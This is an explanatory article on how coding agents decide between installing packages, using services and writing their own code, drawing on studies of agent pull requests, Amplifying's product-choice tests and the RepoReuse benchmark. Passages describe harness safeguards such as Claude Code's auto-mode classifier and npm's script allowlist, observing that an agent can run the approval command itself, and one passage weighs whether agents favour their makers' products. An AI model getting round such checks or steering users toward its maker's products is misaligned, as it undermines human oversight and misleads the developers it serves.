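# When coding agents should reuse maintained dependencies and when they should write their own code

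## What does a coding agent choose between?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands, until it has finished a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Other people have already published code for most common jobs, so an agent, like a human programmer, often has to decide whether to use that code or write its own. Programmers argued about this choice for years before agents existed. Agents usually make it in the middle of some other task.

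Picture a small web shop, written in JavaScript, that shows prices in several currencies. It fetches the exchange rate from an outside service on every page view, and the pages are slow. The developer types "add caching". A cache is a store of recent answers, so that the program can reuse a rate it fetched a minute ago. The agent has at least seven ways to provide one:

- Use code already in the repository, the project's own collection of source files. Perhaps a colleague wrote a cache for the product search last year, and it would do for exchange rates too.
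- Use the standard library, the modules that come with a programming language and need no installation. JavaScript has a built-in `Map` that stores values under keys, though its entries never expire. Python comes with a ready-made cache, `functools.lru_cache`.
- Call a library that the project has already installed. Many JavaScript projects include Lodash, a collection of utilities, and one of its functions remembers earlier results.
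- Install a new library such as `lru-cache`, which throws out the entries that have gone unused the longest.
- Copy that library's source code into the project and keep it there. Programmers call this vendoring.
- Subscribe to a hosted service, a cache that some company runs on its own servers. This comes with an account, a bill and a network connection.
- Write bespoke code, meaning code for this one project that does what a library or service could have done. Thirty lines would probably be enough here: a `Map`, a timestamp beside each rate, and a check on the timestamp.

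Any of the seven options could satisfy the request and pass the same tests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual benchmarks for coding agents because most of them score only whether the program works, so an agent loses no points for adding a library that duplicates one the project already has.

### From tool call to running code

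Suppose the agent chooses the new library. The model can only request the installation by writing a tool call, which is text containing the command `npm install lru-cache`. The harness, the program around the model that supplies the tools and runs the loop, then either executes the command or holds it back.

Harnesses differ on this point. Codex has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask a person. In the cloud version, OpenAI runs a setup phase that can fetch specified dependencies before the agent starts work. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which a person approves most commands, and an auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews them instead. By November 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the starting point for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. By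 default the classifier lets the agent install whatever the project's own files already list. The software developer Simon Willison quoted part of the rule in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), when auto mode first came out. The quoted text does not extend this permission to commands like `npm install bar`, where the agent picked the package name itself, because of the risk from lookalike names and tampered code. Our shop's command is of that kind, so the classifier has to judge it.

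npm is both a registry and the program that installs packages from it. A registry is a public service that stores packages, and a package is a library published under a name and a version so that other projects can install it. (Python's registry is PyPI.) If the command goes through, the program looks up `lru-cache` in the registry, downloads the newest version, and adds a line to `package.json`. This file is the project's manifest, which lists its direct dependencies, the packages that the project itself requires. A second file, the lock file, records the exact version of everything installed, so that a colleague can install the same code.

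The version has three numbers, say 11.2.0. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, the convention behind this format, maintainers raise the last number for bug fixes that leave the package's public interface alone (a patch release), the middle one for additions that keep old uses working (a minor release), and the first for changes that may break them (a major release). npm normally writes `^11.2.0` into the manifest, where the caret permits any later patch or minor release but not version 12. Maintainers sometimes misjudge which changes are breaking, so a release within the permitted range can still break existing uses.

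Next, npm reads the downloaded package's manifest, fetches the packages it lists, and does the same for each of those. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies. A small cache may bring none, but they add up over a project. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?*, an essay by a programmer about his own software, reports 20 direct dependencies and 161 indirect ones. A flaw in any of them, direct or indirect, is a flaw in the program.

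npm used to run a package's install scripts automatically on the developer's machine. In July, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the end of that default with npm version 12, which runs scripts from dependencies only if the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had described the procedure a month earlier. The developer lists the pending scripts, approves the trusted ones and saves the resulting allowlist in `package.json`. Older versions of npm still run install scripts automatically. Approval is a shell command, which an agent can run as easily as a person can.

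So with a current version of npm, none of the package's code has run yet. It first runs when the agent adds an import line to the shop's code and starts the tests. From then on, the package runs as part of the shop, generally with access to everything the shop can reach.

Some months later, somebody may find a security flaw in the package and publish an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected. The command `npm audit` checks a project's installed versions against these advisories. The version numbers partly indicate how much work the repair will take, and Singla and colleagues use them to estimate it. If the first safe release is only a patch away, the upgrade should be easy, while a new major version may force the developers to rewrite every call to the package.

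### What each side costs

A dependency therefore still takes work after it is installed. Someone has to follow its updates and advisories and trust its maintainers, who are usually strangers. The project also takes in a lot of code it never calls. Singla and Davis (2026), two software engineering researchers at Purdue University, describe this as a mismatch of size, because a project may need one narrow function but must adopt, check and maintain the whole package to get it. The shop, for example, needs to store only a few exchange rates, but it installs a general-purpose cache with options for many kinds of programs.

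Custom code avoids these problems but creates others. The shop's developers must test it, fix it when it breaks, and still understand it two years later, when they may all have forgotten asking for it. Nobody else runs the code, so no one will publish an advisory if it has a flaw.

The other options mix the two. A vendored copy isn't affected by changes at the registry, but it no longer gets fixes automatically. A hosted service removes the upkeep but adds a bill, and an outage there can take the shop down. Reusing the colleague's search cache probably takes the least work, though a later change made for the search can break the prices.

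### Left-pad and the quarrel over tiny packages

The best-known episode in the older debate is the removal of `left-pad`, a package that adds characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. The programmer Azer Koçulu had published it on the npm registry, along with a package named `kik`. The messaging company Kik wanted that name, and npm, the company that then ran the registry, sided with Kik. Koçulu responded by deleting all 273 of his packages. npm's account, *kik, left-pad, and npm* (2016), dates the first failures to shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March. The company was soon seeing hundreds of failures a minute, as projects that depended on `left-pad`, directly or through other packages, stopped installing.

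Another developer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, as version 1.0.0, but the errors continued. Large projects, including the JavaScript compiler Babel, were getting `left-pad` through a package called `line-numbers`, which required exactly version 0.0.3. npm then restored the original from a backup, which it had never done before, ending two and a half hours of disruption. The company promised to make it harder to delete a package that others need, and harder for a malicious stranger to take over an abandoned name. The immediate problem was the registry's deletion rule, but most of the argument afterwards was about why so many programs depended on someone else's package for such a small task.

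In *Why Do Developers Use Trivial Packages?*, Abdalkareem, Nourry and colleagues (2017) measured how common trivial packages are. They asked 12 people, mostly graduate students, which of 16 packages they considered trivial, and used the answers to define a trivial package as one with at most 35 lines of JavaScript and a complexity score (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code) of at most 10. By that definition, 16.8% of 231,092 npm packages were trivial, and 10.9% of 38,807 applications depended directly on at least one.

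Then they surveyed 88 developers who used such packages. Of these, 57.9% saw nothing wrong with the practice and 23.9% called it bad. The most common reason for using the packages, given by 54.6%, was that they are well written and well tested, but only 45.2% of trivial packages had any tests. Larger packages did only slightly better, so this is more a reason to distrust packages in general than small ones in particular. The most common complaint was the burden of maintaining extra dependencies. This concern was justified, since 43.7% of trivial packages had dependencies of their own, and 11.5% had more than 20, which are installed along with the package.

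Opinion also varies by language. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) cites a study in which 70.3% of Python developers called using trivial packages bad practice. One likely reason is that Python's standard library covers much of what JavaScript programmers have had to install.

Tiny packages are apparently no more dangerous than big ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) compared known vulnerabilities across 3,220 npm packages and found a negligible difference, with the larger ones very slightly worse. A few trivial packages showed more than 100 vulnerabilities each, but 35 lines of code can hardly contain that many, so most presumably came from dependencies, which `npm audit` also counts.

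Neglect is harder to judge, because a package that gets no updates may be abandoned or simply finished. The package `is-number`, which checks whether a value is a number, could be either. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) reports that it had four contributors and no update in six years, while a user pleading for some improvements put its downloads at 69 million a week.

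### Cox's essay

Russ Cox, who had worked on dependency management at Google and for the Go programming language, made the fullest case for caution in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019). When installing a library took tedious manual work, programmers did it only for big libraries and wrote small functions themselves. Programs like npm made installation almost effortless, so even packages of a few lines began to make sense. Cox's example, `escape-string-regexp`, has eight lines, and 30% of the 750,000 packages then on npm depended on it, directly or through other packages. Programmers also have less basis for trusting the code they install. They once bought software from a known company under a contract, and later used free libraries with long-established reputations. Now they run code from strangers because it is easy and seems to work.

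Cox calculates the expected harm from a bad dependency by multiplying the harm of each possible bad outcome by its probability and adding the results. In a hobby project, nearly every bad outcome does almost no harm, so the probabilities hardly matter. They matter a great deal in software that a company must run for years, and Cox recommends checking a package's documentation, code, tests, open bug reports, security history, licence and own dependencies before adopting it. If a project needs only a small part of the package, copying that part may be simplest, in line with the Go programmers' saying that "A little copying is better than a little dependency." The developer who copies the code then has to maintain it and fix its bugs.

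Cox does not oppose using dependencies, and the essay argues just as firmly for keeping them up to date. On 7 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, disclosed a vulnerability and released the fix. The credit bureau Equifax received a warning the next day and scanned its systems twice, but both scans missed a group of public web servers. Attackers found those servers in May and stole data on 148 million people. Equifax had the warning and the fix but no reliable record of where it was running Struts.

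Cox also doubted that any developer does the full inspection for every new dependency, and admitted to doing only part of it for some. Most of the time, Cox wrote, the whole decision is "let's see what happens."

### What agents changed

Package managers made it easy to install other people's code, but coding agents have now made it much faster to write a replacement. Singla and Davis needed a converter from one format for mathematical formulas to another, for a tool that handles Microsoft Office documents. They first compared the existing converters, but adopting one would have meant vetting it, sorting out its licence and adding a Java runtime to their servers. So they asked Claude to write one instead. It took an hour, and the result, 1,400 lines with another 1,500 lines of tests, passed their checks on the first try. The job was well suited to an agent because there were only about thirty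 kinds of element to convert and an official Microsoft toolkit could check the output. The two researchers say plainly that one anecdote does not show that every converter should be rewritten. But when a day's work takes an hour, the time a package saves is no longer enough reason by itself to choose it. They also propose having agents replace packages that a project already uses, which they call regeneration.

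Agents could also make it easier to vet a package. Cox thought people would skip the tedious work of reading its source, running its tests and going through its bug reports. An agent can do a fair amount of this work in minutes, but only if a user asks for it or the agent initiates it.

The other change is that the developer may not notice the choice. A programmer who typed `npm install` knew about it, but when an agent installs a package, the command is one among dozens. A request for approval does not guarantee attention either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Bespoke code is even easier to miss. In auto mode, Claude Code edits ordinary files in the project's folder without review by the classifier, so installing a new package requires a check that writing a thirty-line cache does not. The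 developer who reviews the finished work sees either a new line in `package.json` or a new file of reasonable-looking JavaScript, but not the search cache that would have done the job.

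## How often do agents use libraries and services, and how often do they write their own code?

Agents often submit changes to open-source projects as pull requests, which are public proposals that the maintainers can merge or reject. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin) in 1,832 projects. They searched the added lines for import statements, which let a source file use a library, and for new entries in the project's manifest.

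Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests, and at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with the language, in 21.8%. But only 345 pull requests (1.3%) added a dependency, so when an agent starts using an external library in a file, the project has usually installed it already. The share of pull requests that added a dependency ranged from 6.1% in C# to 0.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, which Twist and Zhang count together, with Python at 2.8% and Go at 0.2%.

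The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, an average of about six each, largely because a few set up whole new projects. The agents stated a version for 75% of the additions. They always did so in JavaScript and Go, but the manifests of those languages call for a version in each entry. Python's simplest manifest accepts a bare package name, and agents still gave a version for 82.5% of the additions there. Many of the new packages were test frameworks and other developers' tools, which do not run in the finished product. In Python, though, the packages that agents added most often included `requests`, `openai` and `numpy`, which programs use when they run.

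Twist and Zhang doubt that the low rate of additions reflects good judgment. Agents often had trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them, so they may have avoided new dependencies for practical reasons. Many of the changes were presumably also small repairs that needed none. The agents are also old by now, since the collection runs from 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025 (*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, 2026). Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests from which Twist and Zhang drew theirs, and Claude Code wrote only 459 (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026).

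Singla and colleagues analysed the same collection and found that 45% of agents' dependency changes were additions. This is much higher than Twist and Zhang's 1.3% because it is a share of dependency changes, whereas the 1.3% is a share of all pull requests, the great majority of which don't change the manifest. For example, if one of 100 pull requests adds nine packages, another updates eleven, and the other 98 change no dependencies, then 1% of the pull requests add a dependency, but 45% of the dependency changes (9 of 20) are additions.

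This reconciles the percentages but not the totals. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions. That is eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more pull requests, and seven package ecosystems instead of four languages, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The two teams' programs probably differed in what they recognized as a new dependency. Twist and Zhang's JavaScript count looks especially low, at nine pull requests out of 7,480, because JavaScript programmers are known for installing tiny packages. The 1.3% is best taken as a low estimate.

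When the agents added nothing, they may have called an installed library or written their own version of one. Neither count distinguishes these cases, and Twist and Zhang leave the question to later work.

### Claude Code in new projects

Observing the choice directly requires giving an agent a job that an outside product could do, without mentioning the product. Amplifying (2026), which sells makers of developer tools data on how often agents choose their products, has run several such tests. Ong and Vikati (2026) reported the first in February in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They set up four small new projects: a web application, a Python service, an app that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line tool. They gave Claude Code requests from 20 categories, each worded in five ways, such as "add user authentication" or "i need a database, what should i use". They ran every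 prompt three times with each of three models, resetting the project between runs so that no answer could influence the next.

Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear first choice. In more than half of the others, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission. Custom code was the first choice in 252 cases, or 12% of the 2,073. No single product was chosen as often, but that comparison favours custom code because it can be chosen in many categories, while a payment company's product can be chosen in only one. The classification was also rough. Claude Code itself extracted the choices from the responses, and when Ong and Vikati checked 50 of those labelled custom, only about 80% clearly were.

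Amplifying later ran the same prompts on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Amplifying, July 2026) reports that the share of custom code was 21.4% for Fable 5, nearly twice the 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The table gives each model's share overall and in six categories where agents often write their own code.

| Custom code as a share of choices | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
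|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Monitoring and error tracking | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication (user login) | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

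Caching changed the most. Given the same "add caching" prompt as in the web shop, but in the Python service, Sonnet 4.5 planned to use Redis, a separate program that keeps data in memory and can share it among several servers. Fable 5 wrote and tested a small cache with expiring entries inside the service. However, the 57% represents 16 of 28 choices, all from five wordings of one request in two of the projects. The rise holds within caching and monitoring, but email ended about where it began and feature flags peaked with Opus 4.6, so Amplifying's claim that the rise holds within individual categories is only partly true.

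The overall rise in custom builds owes little to the greater weight of feature flags in the Fable 5 results. Agents mostly build feature flags themselves, and all 45 of Fable 5's feature-flag responses had a clear choice, whereas 41% of those in February did not. Without feature flags, the share of custom builds still rises from 9.9% for the three older models together to 18.3% for Fable 5.

Amplifying attributes the rise to the new generation of models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose training data both run to January 2026, had rates within a percentage point of each other, and they agreed on whether to build in 95% of the 248 prompts that both answered. This is decent evidence that the result isn't specific to one model. But the harness could still have contributed, because Anthropic was changing it too. Amplifying's February test used version 2.1.39 of Claude Code, and a test in March used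 2.1.78.

In other categories, Fable 5 never built its own solution. It chose the payment company Stripe in all 21 payment answers and GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests a project's code after each change, in all 55 answers about build automation. Ong and Vikati had already found rates of 91% for Stripe and 94% for GitHub Actions. Amplifying's explanation is that a capable model can quickly write a cache or a basic login but cannot rebuild Stripe in an afternoon. Code alone would not be enough for payments anyway, because handling them also requires agreements with banks and card networks.

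### What counts as custom code

Code counted as "custom" in these tests can still use packages. In February, Claude Code built the login for the Python service itself every time, and Ong and Vikati counted all of those answers as custom, although the code used `passlib` and `python-jose`, two packages from PyPI. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a plan for an experiment, Lulla and Zhang (2026) count a decision as building only if the agent imports no external package for the job, so the Python login would count as buying under their definition.

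The label also leaves out some cases in which the agent installed nothing. For example, Amplifying counts server-sent events, a standard way for a web server to push updates to a browser, as a tool, and Fable 5 chose them in 12 of 30 answers about real-time updates. The 21.4% therefore mainly measures how often Claude Code passed over products and services, not how often it avoided packages, although Fable 5 did note in several summaries that the new code has no dependencies.

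The share of custom code also depends on the questions asked. In March, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3, using five projects and 12 categories, nearly all of them new. Claude Code wrote custom code in 33% of its answers and Codex in 28%, whereas Opus 4.6 had done so in only 13.7% of its answers in Amplifying's 20-category test. The new categories included tasks that agents often code themselves, such as access control (the rules about which users may do what), where Claude Code wrote its own code in 81% of cases and Codex in 55%. Ong also counted an answer as custom whenever the agent had written an implementation, whatever products it mentioned. A custom share is therefore informative only when compared with others from the same test, and it would be wrong to read the 33% and the 21.4% as a decline.

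In the March test, Codex and Claude Code made fairly similar choices. Their most frequent choice was the same in 7 of the 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Codex wrote custom code more often than Claude Code for sending text messages, but less often for collecting logs.

Amplifying has since tested other agents. In its October list of publications, Amplifying (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, a personal agent that can also build apps, used OpenAI's own platform by default instead of outside services. Another study put the same questions to Claude and to the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, in English and Chinese, and the choices differed. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built every task around a popular package, but Opus 5.5 declared no dependency in 34 of 180 runs, 21 of them on npm tasks.

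All of Amplifying's main results come from small new projects, which probably make agents more likely to write their own code. A project with no users doesn't need a shared cache, and one with no database gives the agent little to connect a service to. If a large company already runs Redis, it might well be sensible for the agent to use it when asked to "add caching". Developers also tend to have their own preferences and accounts, which the prompts deliberately left out.

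Amplifying's commercial interest is another reason for caution. It helps toolmakers get chosen, so a report that agents are passing over commercial tools also advertises its services, and the July report links to its private tests. But Amplifying says that anyone can recompute the July figures from its result files, and the increase from 11% to 21.4% doesn't depend on interpretation. Its advice to toolmakers is more doubtful, because it depends on why the agents made their choices.

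### The reasons agents give

Claude Code often explained its choice, and the explanations Amplifying quotes are mostly about what the project lacked. Fable 5 said it wrote the cache that way because the project had no Redis or database and ran as a single process. It gave a similar reason for feature flags, saying the project had no database or outside services yet, and it fitted the new code to the pricing plans the application already defined.

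An agent also cannot open an account. When Fable 5 had to add a login to the browser app, it considered Supabase, a hosted service that provides a database and user accounts, but wrote the login itself because "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". (An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer to a service.) Amplifying concludes that Fable 5 rejected Supabase only because of the sign-up. But Stripe also needs an account and keys, and it was chosen every time. The sign-up requirement probably leads an agent to reject a service only when the agent can write something that works without that service. The replacement may be much weaker. A login that exists only in the browser is fine for a demonstration, but a user who controls the browser can get around it.

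Fable 5 often treated its own code as temporary. In 53 of the 163 custom builds, it named a product to switch to later, either in the code or in its summary. It named Redis for all 16 caches, usually for when the application runs on more than one server, and the error tracker Sentry for 11 of the 25 monitoring systems. Amplifying calls such a build "a deferred sale". That is optimistic, because Amplifying has no figures on how many developers switch, and a note in a source file is easy to forget.

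Agents also write their own code less often where programmers have already settled on a package. In the March test, both agents usually wrote their own access control in four of the five projects. The fifth project used Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications, and Claude Code chose the established library Pundit in 73% of cases there, while Codex chose it in 80%. Technical limits may also lead agents to write their own code. After one of its custom builds, Codex reported that it could not reach the npm registry from its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, so it could not have installed a package there.

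Some preferences are harder to connect with the project. Codex recommended Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI owns, in 27% of the relevant answers, while Claude Code never made it the first choice. For running JavaScript, Claude Code recommended Anthropic's Bun in 63% of answers and Codex in 13%. Ong warns that this pattern doesn't prove deliberate steering, because differences in training data or documentation could also produce it.

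The explanations agents give for their choices may be wrong. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models which programming languages were best for each of five projects, and separately had them write the initial code. The model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Those were older models without an agent's tools, and Fable 5 may be more consistent. But a stated reason is still weak evidence of what caused a choice, and in June 2026 Lulla and Zhang knew of no controlled experiment on what determines whether agents use a dependency or write their own code. Researchers could easily run one on the sign-up problem by giving the agent working Supabase keys in half of the runs and checking whether it still writes its own login.

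### Libraries that the task did not need

Models can also make the opposite mistake and import a large library when a few lines of plain code would do. Twist and colleagues gave the same eight models 525 small Python tasks, without naming the external libraries that the reference solutions used. The models often imported NumPy, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Depending on the model, the reference solution did not use NumPy in 35% to 45% of the tasks where the model did. One task, for example, asked for lists of random integers and the mean of each list, which Python's standard library can handle.

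The 35% to 45% figure may somewhat overstate needless library use, for two reasons. A reference solution is one programmer's answer, and another programmer might reasonably have used NumPy. The prompt also told the models to import at least one external library, which may have encouraged needless imports. Twist and colleagues checked this by repeating the test on two of the models with other wordings. Making the library optional, or not mentioning libraries at all, did not substantially reduce the use of the most common ones. Only the instruction to use the standard library "unless strictly necessary" had a clear effect. So those two models did tend to import libraries needlessly, even when the prompt didn't require one.

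Each model also used only 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. At least one model imported pandas, a library for tables of data, in 58% of the tasks. None used Polars, a newer library for similar work whose popularity on GitHub was growing twice as fast. The agents in Twist and Zhang's pull requests imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang suggest that an agent chooses more broadly because it can see the whole project. Another possible explanation is that the 1,832 existing projects already had many different libraries installed.

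These results and Amplifying's come from tests too different to show that models used to import too much and now build too much. The eight models in the NumPy study came out between 2022 and 2024, wrote short programs in a single reply, and were usually told to import something. In Amplifying's test, Claude Code added features to a web application and could run what it wrote. Amplifying also doesn't judge whether each custom build was a mistake. Importing NumPy to average a short list is at least unnecessary, but writing a thirty-line cache for a new project may be exactly right.

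Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, put 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to six models from 2024, with no instruction about libraries. The answers imported 87 different libraries, 54% of them external and 41% from the standard library. The researchers conclude that the models rely more on external packages. But they counted each library once, however often it appeared, so a standard module used in fifty answers counted as much as an external package used in one. Their figures show the range of libraries the models knew how to use, but are weak evidence of how often the models chose an external one.

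The external libraries were generally sensible choices, with a median age of almost eight years and a median of one dependency. The remaining four libraries, 4.6% of the total, matched neither the standard library nor a package on PyPI, mostly because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. For instance, `opencv-python` is imported as `cv2`. The models used such names correctly in 24 answers but included the installation command in only five, so a beginner who tried to install `cv2` would have been stuck.

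## Do agents reuse the code already in a repository?

In the web shop, reusing the cache a colleague had written for the product search was probably the option that took the least work. If the agent overlooks that cache and writes another, the repository gains a code clone, which is code that repeats other code, either in its text or only in what it does. Researchers sort clones by how much the text differs. A type 1 clone is an exact copy, apart from spacing and comments. In a type 2 clone, the names of variables or functions also differ, and in a type 3 clone, some lines are also added, removed or changed. A type 4 clone does the same job with different code. The shop's second cache would be a type 4 clone if the agent wrote it without looking at the first.

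Programmers often copy and paste code, which produces the first two types of clone. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) expect agents to produce mostly type 4 clones, because a model writes its code from scratch. Type 4 clones are the hardest to find, since a search for repeated lines misses them.

Duplicated code causes trouble when somebody has to change it. Suppose both caches have the same bug and store an error message from the outside service as if it were an answer. A developer sees the error in the product search and fixes that cache, but has no reason to check the exchange-rate cache, which still has the bug. Huang and colleagues cite a 2009 study, *Do Code Clones Matter?*, for the finding that such inconsistent updates are a primary source of defects. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) points out that cloning can spread security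 flaws in the same way.

The amount of harm clones do is less certain. The press page of GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code changes, quotes an InfoWorld article that links cloned blocks to 15% to 50% more defects. This range is wide and reported second-hand, and the link could arise partly because programmers copy more in code that is already difficult. Some clones are also deliberate. If the search and the prices will soon need different expiry rules, two small caches may be easier to maintain than one with many options.

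### The RepoReuse benchmark

To measure reuse, researchers need to know which existing functions an agent should have called. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, RepoReuse, built from five mature Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts. The benchmark has 75 chains of tasks, each five turns long. In every turn, the agent must add a new file, usually with three functions. It starts each turn with no record of its earlier conversations, but the files it wrote in earlier turns are still there.

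The model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks. It traced the calls between a library's internal functions, picked a few related ones, and wrote a request and a reference solution that calls them. From the second turn on, the reference solution also builds on functions from earlier turns. The request never names the library functions, so the agent has to find them. It lists and briefly describes the functions the agent wrote earlier, and encourages the agent to reuse them. Ma and colleagues deleted the repository's history and tests, which could have revealed the answers. They scored each turn with about eleven hidden tests, whose expected results came from running the reference solution.

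The targets are the functions that the reference solution calls. The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code also calls, and recall is the share whose source code the agent opened during that turn. Ma and colleagues calculate both measures separately for the library's functions and for functions the agent wrote.

Suppose the reference solution for turn 3 calls two library functions and three functions that the agent wrote earlier. The agent opens one of the library functions and all three of its own, so recall is 1/2 for the library and 3/3 for its own code. Its new code calls one of the library functions and two of its own, so reuse is 1/2 for the library and 2/3 for its own code.

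An agent that misses a target may have solved the problem in another way, so a missed target is not necessarily a duplicate. Ma and colleagues count a target as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions the target calls. They leave out Python's built-in functions and targets that call fewer than three others. If the function the agent passed over calls five others and the new code calls four of them, the share is 80%, so the function counts as reimplemented. The whole chain then counts as duplicated from turn 3 onwards, because the extra copy stays in the repository.

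The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains in this state. Suppose one of four chains gets its first duplicate in turn 1, another gets its first in turn 3, and the other two never get one. The rate is then 25% in turns 1 and 2 and 50% in turns 3 through 5.

Ma and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only run shell commands, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

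| Model and harness | Library targets reused | Own targets reused | Turns passing every test | Chains duplicated by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, OpenCode | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, mini-SWE-agent | 68.8% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenCode | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mini-SWE-agent | 62.8% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
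| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 55.3% | 71.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, OpenCode | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, mini-SWE-agent | 48.9% | 67.7% | 27.7% | 57.3% |

So agents reuse existing code more often than not, but they miss a lot of it. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, and DeepSeek's model did best on all four measures. It reused the most code and passed the most tests, but the benchmark's design partly guarantees that reuse helps agents pass. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to write tasks that depend on the library's hidden conventions, such as the order in which it stores coefficients, and an agent that calls the library's own functions is more likely to get those conventions right.

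### From the first turn to the fifth

Averaged over the eight combinations, the share of relevant library functions that agents opened fell from 83.6% in turn 1 to 35.4% in turn 5, but their reuse of library functions fell only from about 65% to 61%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents found the right calls in their own earlier files, where they had already used the library.

The agents' use of their own code declined more. They called 83.9% of their own targets in turn 2 and 69.1% in turn 5, and the rate fell in all eight combinations. This is the study's best evidence that reuse gets worse as a project grows.

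Over the same five turns, the share of duplicated chains rose from 13.8% to 50.8%. That share couldn't fall, because a chain stays counted once it has a duplicate. At a constant 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate each turn, about 52% of chains (1 − 0.862⁵) would have one by turn 5, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more careless. Even a modest, steady rate of duplication adds up over five turns, which is a very short life for a project.

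Meanwhile, pass rates barely changed, so a benchmark that scored only the tests would have missed the duplication. Ma and colleagues write that agents "can solve every task and still degrade the codebase", but on average these agents passed all the tests in fewer than half of the turns.

The reuse rate also has a weakness, which is that it compares agents with a single reference solution that had to call the chosen functions. Another good solution might need only some of them, so even an excellent agent could score below 100%.

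### Why agents rewrite code they have read

Failure to find existing functions cannot explain much of the agents' duplication of their own code, since every combination opened at least 98.9% of its own targets. A target counted as opened even if the agent opened only one line of it, but in at least one case the agent read everything.

In turn 4 of a seaborn chain, DeepSeek's model wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The request in turn 5 was to summarize centred values, and it listed the earlier function. The agent read the function's full source, then wrote the grouping and centring again, in 262 lines. The reference solution took 68 lines because it called the turn 4 function and summarized the output. The agent's version passed all ten tests.

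Ma and colleagues reran the benchmark with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, changing only the note about earlier turns. The agent reused 67.8% of its own targets when the note had the usual list of functions and descriptions, 30.0% when there was no note, and 29.2% when the note contained the complete source code of the earlier files. With the complete source code, the agent had duplicated something in 94.7% of the chains by turn 5.

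The agent did no better with all of its earlier code in the prompt than with none, so it did not lack information. Ma and colleagues conclude that what helps is a compact map of the functions that exist and where to find them. But the note with the list of functions and the note with the source code also differed in other ways, as Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. The list also began by stating that the repository already contained these modules, whereas the other note said only that the agent had submitted the files in earlier rounds, so an agent could easily have taken them for examples to adapt. A rerun with the same encouraging sentence above the source code would show whether the wording or the format made the difference.

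The list also led the agent to read and reuse less of the library. Without it, the agent opened twice as many files per turn and reused 58.9% of the library targets instead of 50.5%. Its reading recall also fell less over the five turns, by 30.5 points instead of 61.6. Every agent in the main test had the list, so the list probably caused some of the drop in reading from 83.6% to 35.4%.

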